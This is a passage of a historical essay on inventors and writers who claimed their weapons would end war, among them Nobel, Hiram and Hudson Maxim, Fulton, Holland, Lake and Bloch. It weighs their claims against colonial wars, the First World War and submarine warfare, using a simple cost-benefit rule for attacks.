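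So the essay was right about why terror failed but wrong about what would follow. Trenches were exactly the kind of ingenious escape its author had in mind. They made the war bearable from week to week, which let governments sustain the losses month after month. He was also too quick to conclude that the Russo-Japanese War had disproved the Polish financier Jan Bloch, who had predicted that modern defences would turn every great battle into a stalemate.

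The essayist was more accurate about Maude's own proposal. Maude thought that nations might fear for their property where they had not feared for their men, so a gun that could wreck a capital from another country might make them hesitate. The essayist doubted it, suspecting that a nation with nothing left but "desolate acres and one gun" would still fight an equally ruined nation that had no gun. In the Second World War, bombers destroyed large parts of many German and Japanese cities, and both governments fought on for months or years afterwards. The essayist's other example was dynamite itself. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, the Americans fired it from a floating battery at the coast defences of Santiago de Cuba, expecting a great deal, and "the result amounted to almost nothing."

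### Armistices, an alliance and a prize

Nobel also looked to diplomacy, not just terror, to prevent war. In the autumn of 1891 Suttner asked him for money for the peace movement, and he sent it with a critical letter, which Peter Nobel quotes. He told her that the movement lacked a programme. Asking governments to disarm only made one look ridiculous, and asking for an international court at once would run into a thousand prejudices. He suggested starting with the smaller step of a compulsory armistice whenever two governments quarrelled, because he thought that nine times out of ten they would calm down while they waited.

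This fits badly with what he told her in Zurich a year later. An armistice works by giving people time, and the weapon he imagined would take that time away. A government that could lose its army in a second would spend the pause worrying that the other side was about to fire.

After the Bern congress, Nobel hired a former Turkish diplomat, Aristarchi Bey, to report on the peace movement and support it in the press. Together they worked out a plan for a league of peoples. They rejected an international tribunal because it would need armed force to carry out its decisions. Suttner told Nobel that peace professionals had already heard and refuted these doubts. Nobel liked Aristarchi but let him go after a year.

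On 7 January 1893 Nobel wrote to Suttner with the proposal he seems to have trusted most, that all states agree to turn together against the first aggressor. He wrote that "then wars will become impossible." Suttner remembers him using nearly the same words in 1876 about a substance or a machine. In the attack rule, such a treaty would cut the attacker's chance of winning and raise its costs, without any new weapon. The hard part is getting the other states to act. The rules of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, included versions of both of Nobel's ideas: a waiting period before war and joint measures against a member that broke the peace. The League didn't stop Japan from taking Manchuria in 1931 or Italy from conquering Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

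The same letter contains the first plan for a peace prize. Nobel wanted to award it every five years, six times in all, because if Europe had not reformed itself in thirty years it would "infallibly relapse into barbarism". The First World War began twenty-one years later. His will of March 1893 left money to the Austrian peace society and asked for special consideration for people who fought the prejudice against a European peace tribunal, so he had evidently not given up on courts. The final will, signed on 27 November 1895, dropped the tribunal. It gave a fifth of the yearly income from his fortune to whoever had done most for fraternity between nations, for "the abolition or reduction of standing armies" and for peace congresses. In Zurich he had expected his factories to end war sooner than the congresses could.

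History Today's *How the Nobel Peace Prize Lost its Way* interprets Nobel's will as a call for worldwide disarmament founded on worldwide law. The will does include disarmament, but its support for worldwide law is less clear because Nobel had removed the tribunal from the text. He had also told Suttner in 1893 that disarmament could come only very slowly.

Suttner had a good deal to do with Nobel's interest in the organised peace movement, which seems to date from their later friendship. In Zurich she promised to keep him informed, and *Alfred Nobel's Private Library, Björkborn* (Erlandsson, 1997) lists copies of her journal. All but one of the dated items of peace literature in his library begin in 1892 or later. Peter Nobel stresses that Alfred was a pacifist before he met her, and traces this to his youth and his reading of Shelley. Suttner won the peace prize herself in 1905. According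 to *Bertha von Suttner*, the biography on the Nobel Prize website, she died on 21 June 1914, while others were preparing a peace congress in Vienna for that September, which the war prevented.

### The obituary and the bad conscience

A more famous explanation of the prizes does not involve Suttner. When Ludvig Nobel died in 1888, the story goes, a French newspaper mistook him for Alfred and announced that "the merchant of death" was dead. Alfred was supposedly so shocked that he gave away his fortune to be remembered for something better.

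Nobody has found the article. Smithsonian magazine's *Blame Sloppy Journalism for the Nobel Prizes* points out that the newspaper usually named, *Ideotie Quotidienne*, seems to exist only in this story, and that every telling relies on the same two quotations. Sachs, who translates the title as "Daily Nonsense", thinks the story is most likely a fabrication and credits a 1959 biography by Nicholas Halasz with spreading it. *Le Figaro* does seem to have printed a mistaken notice, but a milder one, saying that a man who could not easily pass for a benefactor of humanity had died in Cannes. Sachs was an undergraduate when writing about this and took much of it from websites, so the details may be unreliable. A Nobel Foundation spokeswoman quoted by Smithsonian, however, maintains that Nobel did see his own obituary and disliked it, though she doubts that it was his only reason for creating a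 peace prize.

The timing doesn't support the story. Nobel's first letter about a peace prize came nearly five years after the notice in *Le Figaro*, but only a few months after the talks in Zurich. Frängsmyr finds that Nobel had long thought of giving his money away and rewrote his will several times. The idea of the science prizes may go back to 1868, according to both Frängsmyr and Andrews, who writes for History.com. That year the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Nobel and his father an award for discoveries "of practical value to humanity", and Frängsmyr sees an echo of that phrase in the will.

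Without the obituary, there is little evidence that Nobel founded the peace prize out of guilt. Peter Nobel judges that the idea "is not supported by evidence", though he adds that nobody can know for sure. He may be biased as a member of the family, but the order of events supports him. Nobel proposed the prize in January 1893, bought the Bofors gun factory in 1894 and signed the final will in 1895. A man trying to make amends for weapons is unlikely to have bought a gun factory in between. The purchase makes more sense if he thought that the guns and the prize were both ways of ending war, and so felt no guilt.

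## The machine gun as a deterrent: Hiram Maxim

Nobel died in 1896 without the weapon he had wished for in 1876, but some people thought that Hiram Maxim had already built it. In 1897 the *New York Times* called Maxim's machine guns "peace-producing and peace-retaining terrors", saying that their effects had made rulers think harder about how a war might turn out before starting one (quoted in LaFrance, 2016, *People Thought Machine Guns Might Prevent Wars*). The newspaper applied Nobel's argument to a gun that armies could already buy, and by 1914 every great power in Europe had machine guns.

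### What Maxim said about peace

People usually credit Maxim himself with a stronger claim, that his gun would make war impossible. In the most common version of the story, he says this when the English writer Havelock Ellis asks whether the gun would make war more terrible.

Ellis would have had good reason to use such a line, since he wrote at least two long essays on whether war would end, but neither mentions Maxim. *The War Against War*, a chapter of a 1912 book, lists seven forces that Ellis expected to abolish war. One is the growth of armaments, which he thought would end war by costing more than states could bear, not by frightening anyone. *Is War Diminishing?*, written during the First World War, doesn't discuss guns. The exchange may be in one of Ellis's many other books, but it is hearsay until somebody finds it there, and Maxim left plenty of statements of his own.

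In one of his earliest statements about the gun, Maxim was trying to sell it and said nothing about preventing wars. He showed it to a reporter from the *Pall Mall Gazette* in 1885, and a New Zealand newspaper reprinted the interview, now in the national archive, Papers Past, as *The Machine Gun of the Future*. When the reporter asked how long the gun would keep firing, Maxim said it would fire as long as anybody was ready to pay for cartridges. He recommended it for the Sudan, where attackers had broken into a square of British troops at Abu Klea that January and killed Colonel Burnaby, a well-known officer. Maxim claimed that with one of his guns in the square, no attacker would have reached the British line and Burnaby would still be alive.

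Maxim did not make that claim in 1894 either, when *How Death-Dealing Weapons Are Invented* (Papers Past) called him "essentially a man of peace". There, Gatling repeats his humanitarian story from Indianapolis. Maxim's story is that a musket knocked him over and he wondered whether the recoil could be useful.

The nearest thing to a peace claim for the gun is a remark attributed to Maxim after his death. In *Inviting a Review* (1917), a columnist who signed himself Civis reported that Maxim had said the gun would tend to shorten wars. Donne had said much the same of artillery, and it is a far weaker claim than saying the gun would make war impossible. Civis gave no date or occasion for the remark, and thought it would come true only if the people who started the quarrels had to do the fighting.

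Maxim did predict the end of war under his own name, but he expected aeroplanes to bring it about. In an article for *Pearson's Weekly*, reprinted in April 1909 as *Why War's Out of Date* (Papers Past), he wrote that flying machines would make war "so terrible, so deadly, so ghastly in its results" that there would be no more of it. He argued that an enemy could destroy any city under cover of darkness and cloud, however well protected it was. He acknowledged that the victims might be destroying the enemy's cities at the same time, but said this would make nobody more secure. He expected war to end within ten years, a period that turned out to include the First World War.

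This article is better evidence of what Maxim thought about the gun than the Ellis anecdote is. By 1909 armies had been using Maxim guns for about twenty years. If he had believed that they made war impossible, he would have had no reason to look to aeroplanes to do so.

### His brother Hudson

The Maxim who claimed in print that machine guns are humane was Hiram's younger brother Hudson, an inventor of explosives. On the opening pages of *Defenseless America* (1915), a book urging the United States to arm, he wrote, "The quick-firing gun is the greatest life-saving instrument ever invented." This is close to Gatling's promise, and neither is a claim about deterrence.

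Hiram Maxim and his brother Hudson shared a first initial, and both invented weapons and worked on smokeless powder. A quotation from one could easily be attributed to the other, though nothing shows that this happened with the Ellis exchange. American Heritage's *Hiram Maxim* recounts Hudson's claim that Hiram had hired a man to follow him to America and interfere with his work. Hudson was not very optimistic about weapons after the war. In a 1923 piece, Papers Past's *Horrors of Next War*, he forecast that aeroplanes would spread disease over enemy countries, drop rats infected with bubonic plague and smother inland cities in gas.

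### The advice about cutting throats

Maxim's best-known story about the gun's origin is about making money, not peace. *Sir Hiram Maxim and His Gun* (Shain, 1998) quotes it from a letter he sent to *The Times* in July 1915. Maxim wrote that in Vienna in 1882, an American acquaintance told him to forget chemistry and electricity and, if he wanted to make a pile of money, to help the Europeans "cut each other's throats with greater facility".

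Maxim told the story more than once that year. It is in his autobiography, *My Life*, which RootsWeb's *The Canadian Emma Gees* quotes. In his April 1915 article, *A Kick That Killed Millions*, the friend uses different words, which Maxim says he is quoting as nearly as he can recollect after more than thirty years. Other accounts, including PBS's *Hiram Maxim*, place the conversation at the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881. LaFrance says that Maxim made his first sketches of the gun on that Paris trip. If so, advice he heard in Vienna a year later can't have given him the idea.

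The story is weak evidence of why he built the gun, but it shows how he was willing to present himself. He told it to newspaper readers while British and German troops were killing one another with guns based on his patents. A man who thought of the gun as a peacemaker would hardly have chosen that story.

People who wrote about Maxim found the same lack of concern. Werkheiser (2016), in *A Dealer in Death*, describes an interview in which he comes across as modest and "entirely detached" from what his gun could do, though the interview's author plainly disapproved of him. According to an obituary in *The Nation* that Shain quotes, he thought of the gun just as he thought of the improved tools he had made. He did notice how others judged his inventions. Late in life he designed an inhaler for bronchitis, and his friends in the gun trade scolded him for wasting his talents on quackery. LaFrance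 reports that he concluded the world thinks it "very creditable" to invent a killing machine and a disgrace to invent something that prevents suffering.

### Loading by recoil

Maxim's gun reloaded itself using its own recoil, which earlier guns had wasted. On a Gatling, a soldier turned a crank to load, fire and clear the barrels. In Maxim's gun, the recoil from each shot pushed the breech back, which pulled out the empty case, cocked the firing mechanism and brought up the next cartridge from a belt. The gun then closed and fired again, all within a tenth of a second. The gunner had only to aim and hold down the trigger while someone else hooked on new belts. Maxim told the *Pall Mall Gazette* that a strong man could crank a gun at full speed for only about twenty seconds, so the old guns needed three men for each minute of firing.

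Maxim's gun could fire at any speed up to 600 rounds a minute. The magazine *The Engineer* described the levers that set the speed as perhaps "the neatest part of the design", according to Excell's *This week in 1884 Maxim's self-firing machine gun*. A good infantryman with a later bolt-action rifle could fire about 15 aimed shots a minute, so at full speed one Maxim gun fired as many shots as forty riflemen. At that speed, the gun used up a belt of 333 cartridges in 33 seconds and would use 6,000 in ten minutes of continuous fire. The US Army turned the gun down at first because it thought that nobody could supply enough cartridges at the front, according to Invention & Technology's *The Man Behind The Killing Machine*.

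Maxim suggested that a soldier could put the gun well forward of the line and operate it electrically from outside the enemy's range.

### One side with Maxims

Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who was prime minister of the Cape Colony in southern Africa, used the Maxim as a deterrent against an African chief named Sigcau, who had been insolent to a colonial official. Rhodes visited him with an escort and a Maxim, had the gunners mow down a field of maize, and told Sigcau that the same would happen to him and his tribe if they gave more trouble. Rhodes's biographers, whom Shain quotes, say that no trouble followed and that a few police were enough to keep the peace.

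They admired Rhodes, so they may have made the peace sound easier than it was. But Sigcau could see what the gun did and had every reason to believe that Rhodes would use it on him, as Nobel's argument requires. Rhodes faced no such danger because Sigcau had no Maxim, so the gun kept the chief from resisting but nothing deterred the people who wanted his land. In the 1890s, *Cassell's Family Magazine* approvingly called the gun a "sceptre of civilisation" among "savage races", according to Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical's *The Genesis of the Maxim Gun*.

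Rhodes also ran the British South Africa Company, which in 1893 went to war with King Lobengula of Matabeleland, in what is now Zimbabwe. The company sold shares in London, and their price rose and fell with the war news. It promised each volunteer land, twenty gold claims and a share of the loot. The volunteers brought seven Maxims. Lobengula's men fought mainly with shields and short spears.

The National Interest's *Maxim's Machine Gun Slaughtered Hundreds of Thousands of People* reports that the attack on the British column left more than 1,600 Matabele dead, against four casualties in the column. C. J. Chivers, who also doubted Gatling's account of his motives, calls the round numbers "suspicious". He has good reason to, since only the winners counted the dead and a company with shares to sell had an interest in a large total. But Chivers thinks it is unmistakable that a few hundred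 men with a few Maxims had destroyed a king's army. Even if the true figure was only half as high, 200 Matabele died for every casualty in the column.

The test that Maxim had asked for in 1885 took place in the Sudan. In September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army under General Kitchener met the forces of the Khalifa, the Mahdi's successor, at Omdurman. Shain puts the Khalifa's army at 60,000. By the end of the day the victors had counted 11,000 dead on the battlefield, and 48 of Kitchener's men had died. The newspaper editor Sir Edwin Arnold credited "a quiet scientific gentleman living down in Kent", meaning Maxim.

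That gave the Maxim gun too much credit, because Kitchener also had artillery, gunboats on the Nile and infantry with modern rifles. Nobody can say how many of the 11,000 deaths each caused. Shain quotes a war correspondent who thought the Maxims were the deadliest part of the firepower, but who added that their gunners took some time to find the range.

By the attack rule, p × V > C, a government with p = 0.6 and C = 40 gains from a war only if the province is worth more than 40 ÷ 0.6, or about 67. If the attacker has Maxims and the defender has spears, so that p rises to 0.95 and C drops to 5, the province only has to be worth more than about 5. Places that no government would have fought for become worth taking, and a private company can afford the war. Only the defender faces the terrible weapons that were supposed to make C too high, and the defender isn't the one deciding whether to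 attack.

By Fearon's reasoning, a defender who knew this would give up a great deal to avoid fighting. Sigcau, who had seen the maize, apparently did. The Matabele had much less chance to learn this in advance, and one of the company's officers told the gun's manufacturer that the Matabele blamed their defeat on witchcraft. There was also little to bargain over, since the company wanted their country.

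### Both sides with Maxims

In the Boer War, which began in 1899, Britain fought two small republics of Dutch-descended farmers in southern Africa who also had machine guns. The Boers even had the pom-pom, an automatic cannon of Maxim's design that British experts had turned down. Neither side's guns kept the other from fighting. Kitchener had lost 48 men at Omdurman, where he won control of the Sudan. Shain puts the Boer War dead at 22,000 for the Empire and 6,000 for the Boers, leaving out the civilians who died in British camps. Most of the Empire's dead died of disease.

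The armies of 1914 had few machine guns. A British battalion of about 1,000 men had two, and a German regiment of about 3,000 men had six. Yet the opening weeks were among the bloodiest of the war. On 22 August 1914 about 27,000 French soldiers died, by the usual count, many of them while attacking in the open against rifles, field guns and a modest number of machine guns. A British division had 24 machine guns in 1914, and by 1918 it had 64 heavy ones and more than 300 light ones.

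The best-known case against the machine gun is the first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916. British guns had shelled the German lines for a week, but many German machine gunners survived in deep dugouts and came up when the shelling moved on. The British army suffered 57,470 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead. The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson, in their 2005 account of the battle, argue that the attack failed mainly because British shells had not silenced the German machine guns and batteries. Contrary to the popular story, most of the infantry did not walk forward in neat lines.

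Artillery also did most of the damage in the war as a whole. British medical officers classified the wounds of more than 200,000 men and attributed about 59 per cent to shells and mortar bombs and 39 per cent to bullets. Rifles fired many of those bullets, so the machine gun's share must have been well below 39 per cent. The figures leave out men who died before they reached a doctor, and bullets may have killed a larger share of them. But the figures would have to be very wrong for David Lloyd George to have been right when he told the House of Commons in December 1915 that machine guns had caused more than 80 per cent of British casualties so far. He was Minister of Munitions and was trying to get many more machine guns made.

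The military historian Basil Liddell Hart nevertheless wrote that within weeks the armies were "held fast in the grip of Hiram Maxim", and the wound figures don't refute him. Machine guns stopped soldiers from crossing open ground, so they stayed for months in trenches, where shells killed them. The wound figures count those deaths only under artillery. Liddell Hart did overstate the machine gun's role, because barbed wire and quick-firing field guns also held the armies in place.

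### Why the guns did not deter in 1914

The peace among Europe's great powers from 1871 to 1914, which lasted through crises over Morocco and the Balkans, could be cited in support of the *New York Times*'s 1897 view, but it began thirteen years before Maxim patented his gun. The same powers had also avoided fighting one another from 1815 to 1854, when their soldiers had muskets.

The governments of 1914 had bought machine guns and had reports of what they did to men in the open. One explanation for why the guns did not deter them is that their leaders drew the wrong lesson from the colonies. Adam Hochschild, a historian of the war quoted by the American army officer Matt Cavanaugh, says they preferred to look at battles "where victory was swift and the enemy had little firepower". European officers had watched Omdurman from behind the Maxims. The battle showed how easily a modern army could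 win, but it also showed what happens to brave men who charge machine guns, as their own infantry would have to do.

An essay on the website engineerguy argues that officers kept trusting in personal courage except in colonial wars. The National Interest's *Nothing Deadlier* adds that some thought machine guns ungentlemanly. That objection probably explains little, since all the armies concerned had bought the guns. It seems more likely that officers expected their own soldiers to succeed against machine guns where Africans had failed.

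They also had a war between modern armies to study. Observers from Europe followed the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which both sides had machine guns. At Port Arthur, a Russian fortress in Manchuria, the Japanese lost nearly 60,000 men killed and wounded in repeated attacks on trenches, and they took it. Michael Howard, in a 1984 essay called *Men against Fire*, argued that European staffs understood firepower quite well. They concluded from Manchuria that an attack would be horribly expensive and could still succeed if the troops had enough discipline and their generals accepted the losses. (This was also why many soldiers dismissed Jan Bloch's forecast of stalemate.)

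Howard and Hochschild differ over how foolish the generals were. If Howard is right, the generals knew the evidence, and the Japanese victory gave them some reason to conclude, in terms of the attack rule, that the new weapons had raised C and left p about where it was. On that view, a government that wanted the prize badly enough could still think an attack worthwhile. In fact, p had also fallen a great deal against an enemy with enough trenches, reserves and railways.

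Governments also misjudged how long the war would last. Most experts in the summer of 1914 expected a short war, according to History News Network's *When We Think of Industrialization We Think of Henry Ford* (2014), so governments had made few plans to keep their factories supplying a long one.

The German historian Stig Förster has challenged this in the case of top leaders. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the German general staff into the war, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be a long and wearying struggle between whole peoples. In Britain, Kitchener, the war minister, told the cabinet in August 1914 to prepare for a war of years. If Förster is right, some leaders foresaw much of the horror and went ahead anyway, which is stronger evidence against the idea that war can become too terrible to fight than if they had simply misjudged what was coming.

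Part of the reason is that they expected their position to worsen if they stayed at peace. Moltke had said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", because he thought Russia was growing too strong. The attack rule assumes that a government loses nothing by staying at peace. Suppose it expects to lose 30 by waiting, as its rivals arm and its allies weaken. If it expects to gain 60 and lose 80 by fighting, war leaves it 20 behind, which is better than losing 30, so it attacks. To deter that government, its expected losses from war have to exceed 90. A deadlier gun might raise them that far, but anything that made waiting look less dangerous could also deter it. If its leaders expected to lose only 10 by waiting, war losses of 80 would already be enough to deter them.

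## Defences no attacker could beat: Fulton, the submarine builders and Tesla

The machine guns of 1914 made attacking much harder than most generals expected, though nobody had designed them to keep the peace that way. A century earlier, Robert Fulton had set out to do exactly that at sea. Unlike Nobel's argument, his didn't depend on rulers recoiling in horror, only on admirals concluding that their ships would probably sink before they achieved anything. In terms of the attack rule, Fulton wanted to lower p until no prize was worth an attack.

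### Fifty boats against one ship

Fulton used "torpedo" to mean a copper case of gunpowder that exploded under a ship. One kind was anchored on a line, floating ten feet or more below the surface, and went off when a ship struck its lever. Fulton wanted a hundred or more of these in the Narrows, the entrance to New York harbour. An enemy could send boats to sweep them up, but the crews would have to work under fire from the shore and could never know whether the defenders had laid five or five hundred.

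The other way was to row up to the ship and harpoon it. A gun in the boat's stern fired a harpoon into the ship's bow, and the crew rowed off. The harpoon's line then pulled the torpedo into the water, which started a clockwork fuse. The tide or the ship's own motion carried the torpedo under the keel. Fulton compared the cost of this method with that of a warship carrying the same number of men.

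| | One 80-gun ship | Fifty torpedo boats |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 600 (12 to a boat) |
| Ship or boats | $400,000 | $5,000 |
| Torpedoes and harpoon guns | – | $9,000 |
| Small arms | – | $7,300 |
| Contingencies | – | $3,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $24,300 |

For the price of the ship, a government could fit out more than 800 armed boats.

Fulton admitted that the ship would kill some of the rowers, but he thought they would be in danger only briefly. At five miles an hour a boat covers nearly 150 yards a minute. If it came under fire 300 yards from the ship, it would be shot at for two minutes each way, at night, by gunners who could not aim at it. Twenty-five boats would close on each side of the bow, and one explosion would be enough. He asked his readers whether the chances were not "fifty to one against the ship" that she would blow up before she could kill two hundred men, but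 he didn't explain how he got that figure.

Fulton had tested the parts of his method separately but never together. He had fired the harpoon at a target fifteen or twenty times without missing, and he had blown up two anchored, undefended brigs, though the second, at New York in 1807, took three attempts. When British crews used his torpedoes against two French gun-brigs off Boulogne on 1 October 1805, the charges exploded beside the hulls and did no harm. Fulton concluded that they had been too heavy and had hung straight down instead of swinging under the keel. He was probably right, since his lighter version destroyed the brig *Dorothea* two weeks later.

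The calculation also assumed that the ship's only defence would be gunfire. When Congress paid for a trial in 1810, the navy hung nets and heavy spars around the brig *Argus*, and Fulton's boats couldn't get past them.

### From the harbour to perpetual peace

Fulton hoped that his invention would bring "perpetual peace between nations that are separated by the ocean". He reasoned that if a few boats could sink one ship, 240 boats could destroy twenty ships in a harbour within an hour. France could clear the English Channel in the same way. Even if Britain stationed a hundred 80-gun ships off Boulogne, 5,000 boats could beat them, and the boats would cost $1.4 million, the price of three or four such ships. If the strongest navy in the world had to retreat there, he argued, warships would have to give way to the same attack in every other sea. Governments would give them up, and without them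 nobody could cross an ocean to attack anyone.

Fulton's argument about the Channel does not extend to every other sea. He himself estimated that boats could chase a ship for eight or ten leagues, which is 24 to 30 miles. Beyond that, a fleet was as safe as before and could still stop merchant ships, so an admiral could keep up a blockade by moving further out.

Fulton was sure that his boats could do no harm at long range either. A nation could not send them to sea to prey on trade, he wrote, or to foreign countries to conquer them, "and therefore the seas must be free". This was reasonable for a rowing boat 27 feet long. But a few lines earlier he had explained how 2,000 of them could seize control of the Channel's commerce and so "command the British nation". England depended on trade more than France did, so French boats could ruin it by attacking its merchant ships. Napoleon could then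 show his "magnanimity of soul" by granting the English free commerce. Fulton's plan for free seas therefore began with a war on merchant shipping and relied on the conqueror being generous afterwards.

Earl St Vincent, a former head of the Royal Navy, saw this in 1805. He told Fulton that the prime minister, William Pitt, was a fool to encourage a kind of war that the masters of the sea did not want and that might cost them their position. Uhlig (2004), in *The Submarine, 1776–1918*, calls this fine strategic thinking. St Vincent expected the torpedo to change who won at sea, and he had no reason to think it would stop anyone fighting.

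Fulton had asked Congress for 650 boats and 2,700 torpedoes to defend six American ports, at a cost of $531,000. Congress didn't buy them. In March 1813, during a war with Britain, he had thirteen torpedoes ready for New York and regretted not having enough for Chesapeake Bay, the route taken by the British army that burned Washington in 1814.

### Inhumanity and piracy

Fulton's critics said it was barbarous to blow up a ship with all her crew. He agreed, but said all wars are barbarous, "and particularly wars of offence". He gave as examples a warship firing into a peaceful merchant vessel and the British bombardment of Copenhagen in 1807, which killed women and children. He expected the British to do the same to New York, and concluded that if torpedoes prevented this, "the invention must be humane".

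He also compared his torpedoes to the mines used in sieges. When besiegers had dug a mine under a fortress and packed it with powder, custom required them to warn the commander. If he refused to surrender, the deaths were his fault. America would likewise tell the Europeans about its torpedoes, so a captain who sailed in among them would be to blame. This is a reasonable argument for a warship entering a foreign harbour, since the captain has been warned and can stay away.

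Other critics thought the torpedo would help pirates. Fulton answered that muskets had not increased highway robbery, because society combines against robbers. A pirate would need skilled workmen to make a torpedo and a port for his prize, and somebody would inform on him. This is a good answer about private criminals, but a government has its own workmen and ports, and the people there won't inform on it.

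### Holland, Lake and the submarine as peacemaker

The submarine removed the limit on range that Fulton had relied on. Its longer range let it defend a coast much further out than a rowing boat could, but also let it reach other countries' coasts.

John Holland, an Irish-born schoolteacher in New Jersey, first intended his submarine for attack. According to American Heritage's *Father of the Modern Submarine*, he began planning it because he was worried about Britain's future fleet of iron warships. The US Navy turned down his design in 1875, so he took money from the Fenians, Irish revolutionaries who were raising funds for a campaign against Britain. Someone in the movement proposed hiding several small submarines inside an ordinary-looking freighter and releasing them underwater in a harbour full of British warships. Whether Holland approved is unknown. In 1883, after quarrelling among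 themselves, the Fenians stole his second boat, but they couldn't steer it.

The US Navy bought John Holland's submarine, the *Holland*, in April 1900. That December he wrote an article about what such boats could do, *Future of the Submarine Boat* (Holland, 1901, reprint). He argued that there was no defence against submarines. "You cannot fight submarines with submarines," he wrote, because nobody can see under water. He thought a large enough fleet of submarines could protect New York against all the world's surface navies combined, but a single enemy submarine with a fearless crew could still get in and destroy the docks. He rejected the view that submarines were useful only for guarding coasts, and was planning to send one 3,496 miles across the Atlantic, partly to show that a fleet of them could attack a foreign shore.

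Simon Lake, his main American rival, drew a peaceful conclusion from the same fact about submarines. In March 1915, seven months into the First World War, he published a magazine article on submarine warfare "as applied to international peace". University of Houston's *Submarines in 1915* quotes the article's closing claim that the submarine was "the most potent influence that has been conceived" for permanent peace between maritime nations.

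Others shared Lake's view. *Submarine War Against War*, a September 1913 newspaper article by Ferguson, quotes an American commander who expected submarines to be a vital force for peace, and a German vice-admiral who called them "a safeguard of peace" because they made any attacker run a serious risk. Ferguson also drew on the historian Brooks Adams's theory that civilisation advances when defence is stronger than attack. An earlier inventor, Josiah Tuck, had named his submarine the *Peacemaker*.

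Lake (1918) sets out the reasoning most clearly in *The Submarine in War and Peace*. He expected submarines to become as fast as battleships, so that no surface warship could escape them and no invading army could cross the sea. He argued that submarines couldn't fight one another because they couldn't see one another. Two maritime nations at war could therefore only blockade each other's ports, and "a commercial deadlock of this sort will soon be ended by mutual agreement". Even a small country would need only a few slow submarines to be safe from invasion.

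But the two sides in such a deadlock may not suffer equally. Fulton wrote in 1810 that the advantage would go to the nation "least dependent on commerce". An island that imports its food will go hungry long before a country that can grow its own or buy it overland, so the island's enemy has a reason to prolong the deadlock.

Lake did not always describe his boats as peaceful, either. In January 1915, two months before the article on peace, he told readers of *Scientific American* that his mine-evading design could enter enemy territory and "destroy his merchant ships and warships in their own harbors". The magazine's *Extreme Submarine, 1915* reproduces the passage. His customers had included Russia and Austria-Hungary, which were by then at war with each other.

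### What submarines did from 1914 to 1918

Submarines did some of what their builders had promised. On 22 September 1914, one German submarine sank three old British cruisers in little more than an hour and killed about 1,400 men. After losses like this, the British fleet kept well away from the German coast. Neither Britain nor Germany was invaded by sea. But Uhlig finds that British submarines failed at guarding harbours, the job the Royal Navy had first wanted them for, and did much better at ambushing German warships hundreds of miles from home.

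Britain still blockaded Germany from a distance, with cruisers in the northern seas. They ended Germany's overseas trade and detained more than seven hundred neutral ships carrying cargo bound for it. Fulton's argument did not account for a distant blockade, which left Germans hungry even though Germany could make its own coastal waters deadly.

Something close to Lake's deadlock existed by early 1915, but it did not produce an agreement. Germany tried to break it with submarines. On 7 May 1915, two months after Lake's article, the submarine *U-20* sank the British passenger liner *Lusitania* with a single torpedo, killing about 1,200 people, 128 of them American. Before she sailed, the German embassy had warned in American newspapers that passengers travelled on British ships at their own risk. The embassy was applying Fulton's argument about the siege to civilians instead of a fortress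 commander.

Lake blamed such sinkings on "a certain group of autocrats". He wrote that he had always feared pirates might use submarines, but that no inventor had expected a recognised government to use them that way. The boat's design explains the sinkings better than the Kaiser's character does. A submarine was slow under water and easy to sink on the surface, so a captain who came up to give a warning risked being rammed or shot. He also had no room for survivors. Uhlig writes that captains often torpedoed ships without warning because they dared do it no other way. A democracy adopted the same practice in the next world war, when the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

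In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to ask for peace within five months. Germany's leaders knew that this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they expected to win before American troops could matter. In February 1917 they ordered their submarine captains to sink any ship they found around Britain. The captains beat the target in April, when they sank about 860,000 tons and one in four merchant ships leaving British ports failed to return. Over the year they sank roughly six million tons. Britain didn't ask for peace, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

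The remedy was the convoy. When thirty or fifty merchant ships cross together, the rest of the sea is empty, and a submarine captain may see nothing for weeks. If he finds a convoy, he must also contend with its escorts. Over about two weeks in May 1918, thirty-six convoys passed through an area southwest of the British Isles where eight German submarines were waiting. The submarines found five of the convoys and sank three ships. A British admiral whom Uhlig cites thought eight submarines would probably have sunk a hundred ships or more in the same time a year earlier.

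Over the whole war, Germany had only about 350 submarines and lost half of them, but they sank about 5,000 ships, or twelve million tons. The financial imbalance was as great as in Fulton's comparison of fifty boats with one ship, but nearly all the ships sunk were merchant vessels, which Fulton had said such weapons could not hunt across the sea.

The Spectator (1919), reviewing Lake's book two months after the armistice, pointed out that British submarines had sunk a fair number of German ones, though Lake kept repeating that submarines could not fight submarines. He had also doubted the value of convoys. In October 1939, a month into the Second World War, Lake (1939) wrote in *Blockades and Submarines* that he had heard Germany had sixty submarines and shipyards able to build twelve more a month. He asked whether they could smash the British blockade this time.

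### Ivan Bloch's stalemate

Ivan (or Jan) Bloch, a financier who was not selling a weapon, also expected defence to win. He forecast a stalemate in six volumes about the next war, but many soldiers dismissed the forecast. A short English version, *Is War Now Impossible?*, appeared in 1899.

Bloch based his argument on firepower. The Spectator, reviewing the book that November, repeated his estimates that the current rifle was five times as deadly as the one French soldiers had carried in 1870, and that the next would be forty times as effective. In a conversation that the blog Isegoria reprints, he put French artillery at 116 times as deadly as in 1870. These multiples are too exact to take literally, but his conclusion didn't depend on them. He expected soldiers facing such fire to dig in. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Slippery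 Elm's *blàr anam*. Neither army would be able to reach the other, and the war would become "a long period of continually increasing strain" on both sides' resources, until one country ran out and lost.

This describes the Western Front from late 1914 to early 1918 very well. It fits the Eastern Front less well, because the line there was longer and armies moved much more.

Bloch meant by "impossible" that great powers could no longer win a war against each other without unbearable harm to themselves. He accepted that small frontier wars would continue. *The Great War* (Herrmann, 2016), an essay in Bloch's memory, gives the full formula as "impossible, except at the price of suicide". But the popular version was simpler. The preface to *Modern Weapons and Modern War* (Bloch, 1900) said that no war was coming.

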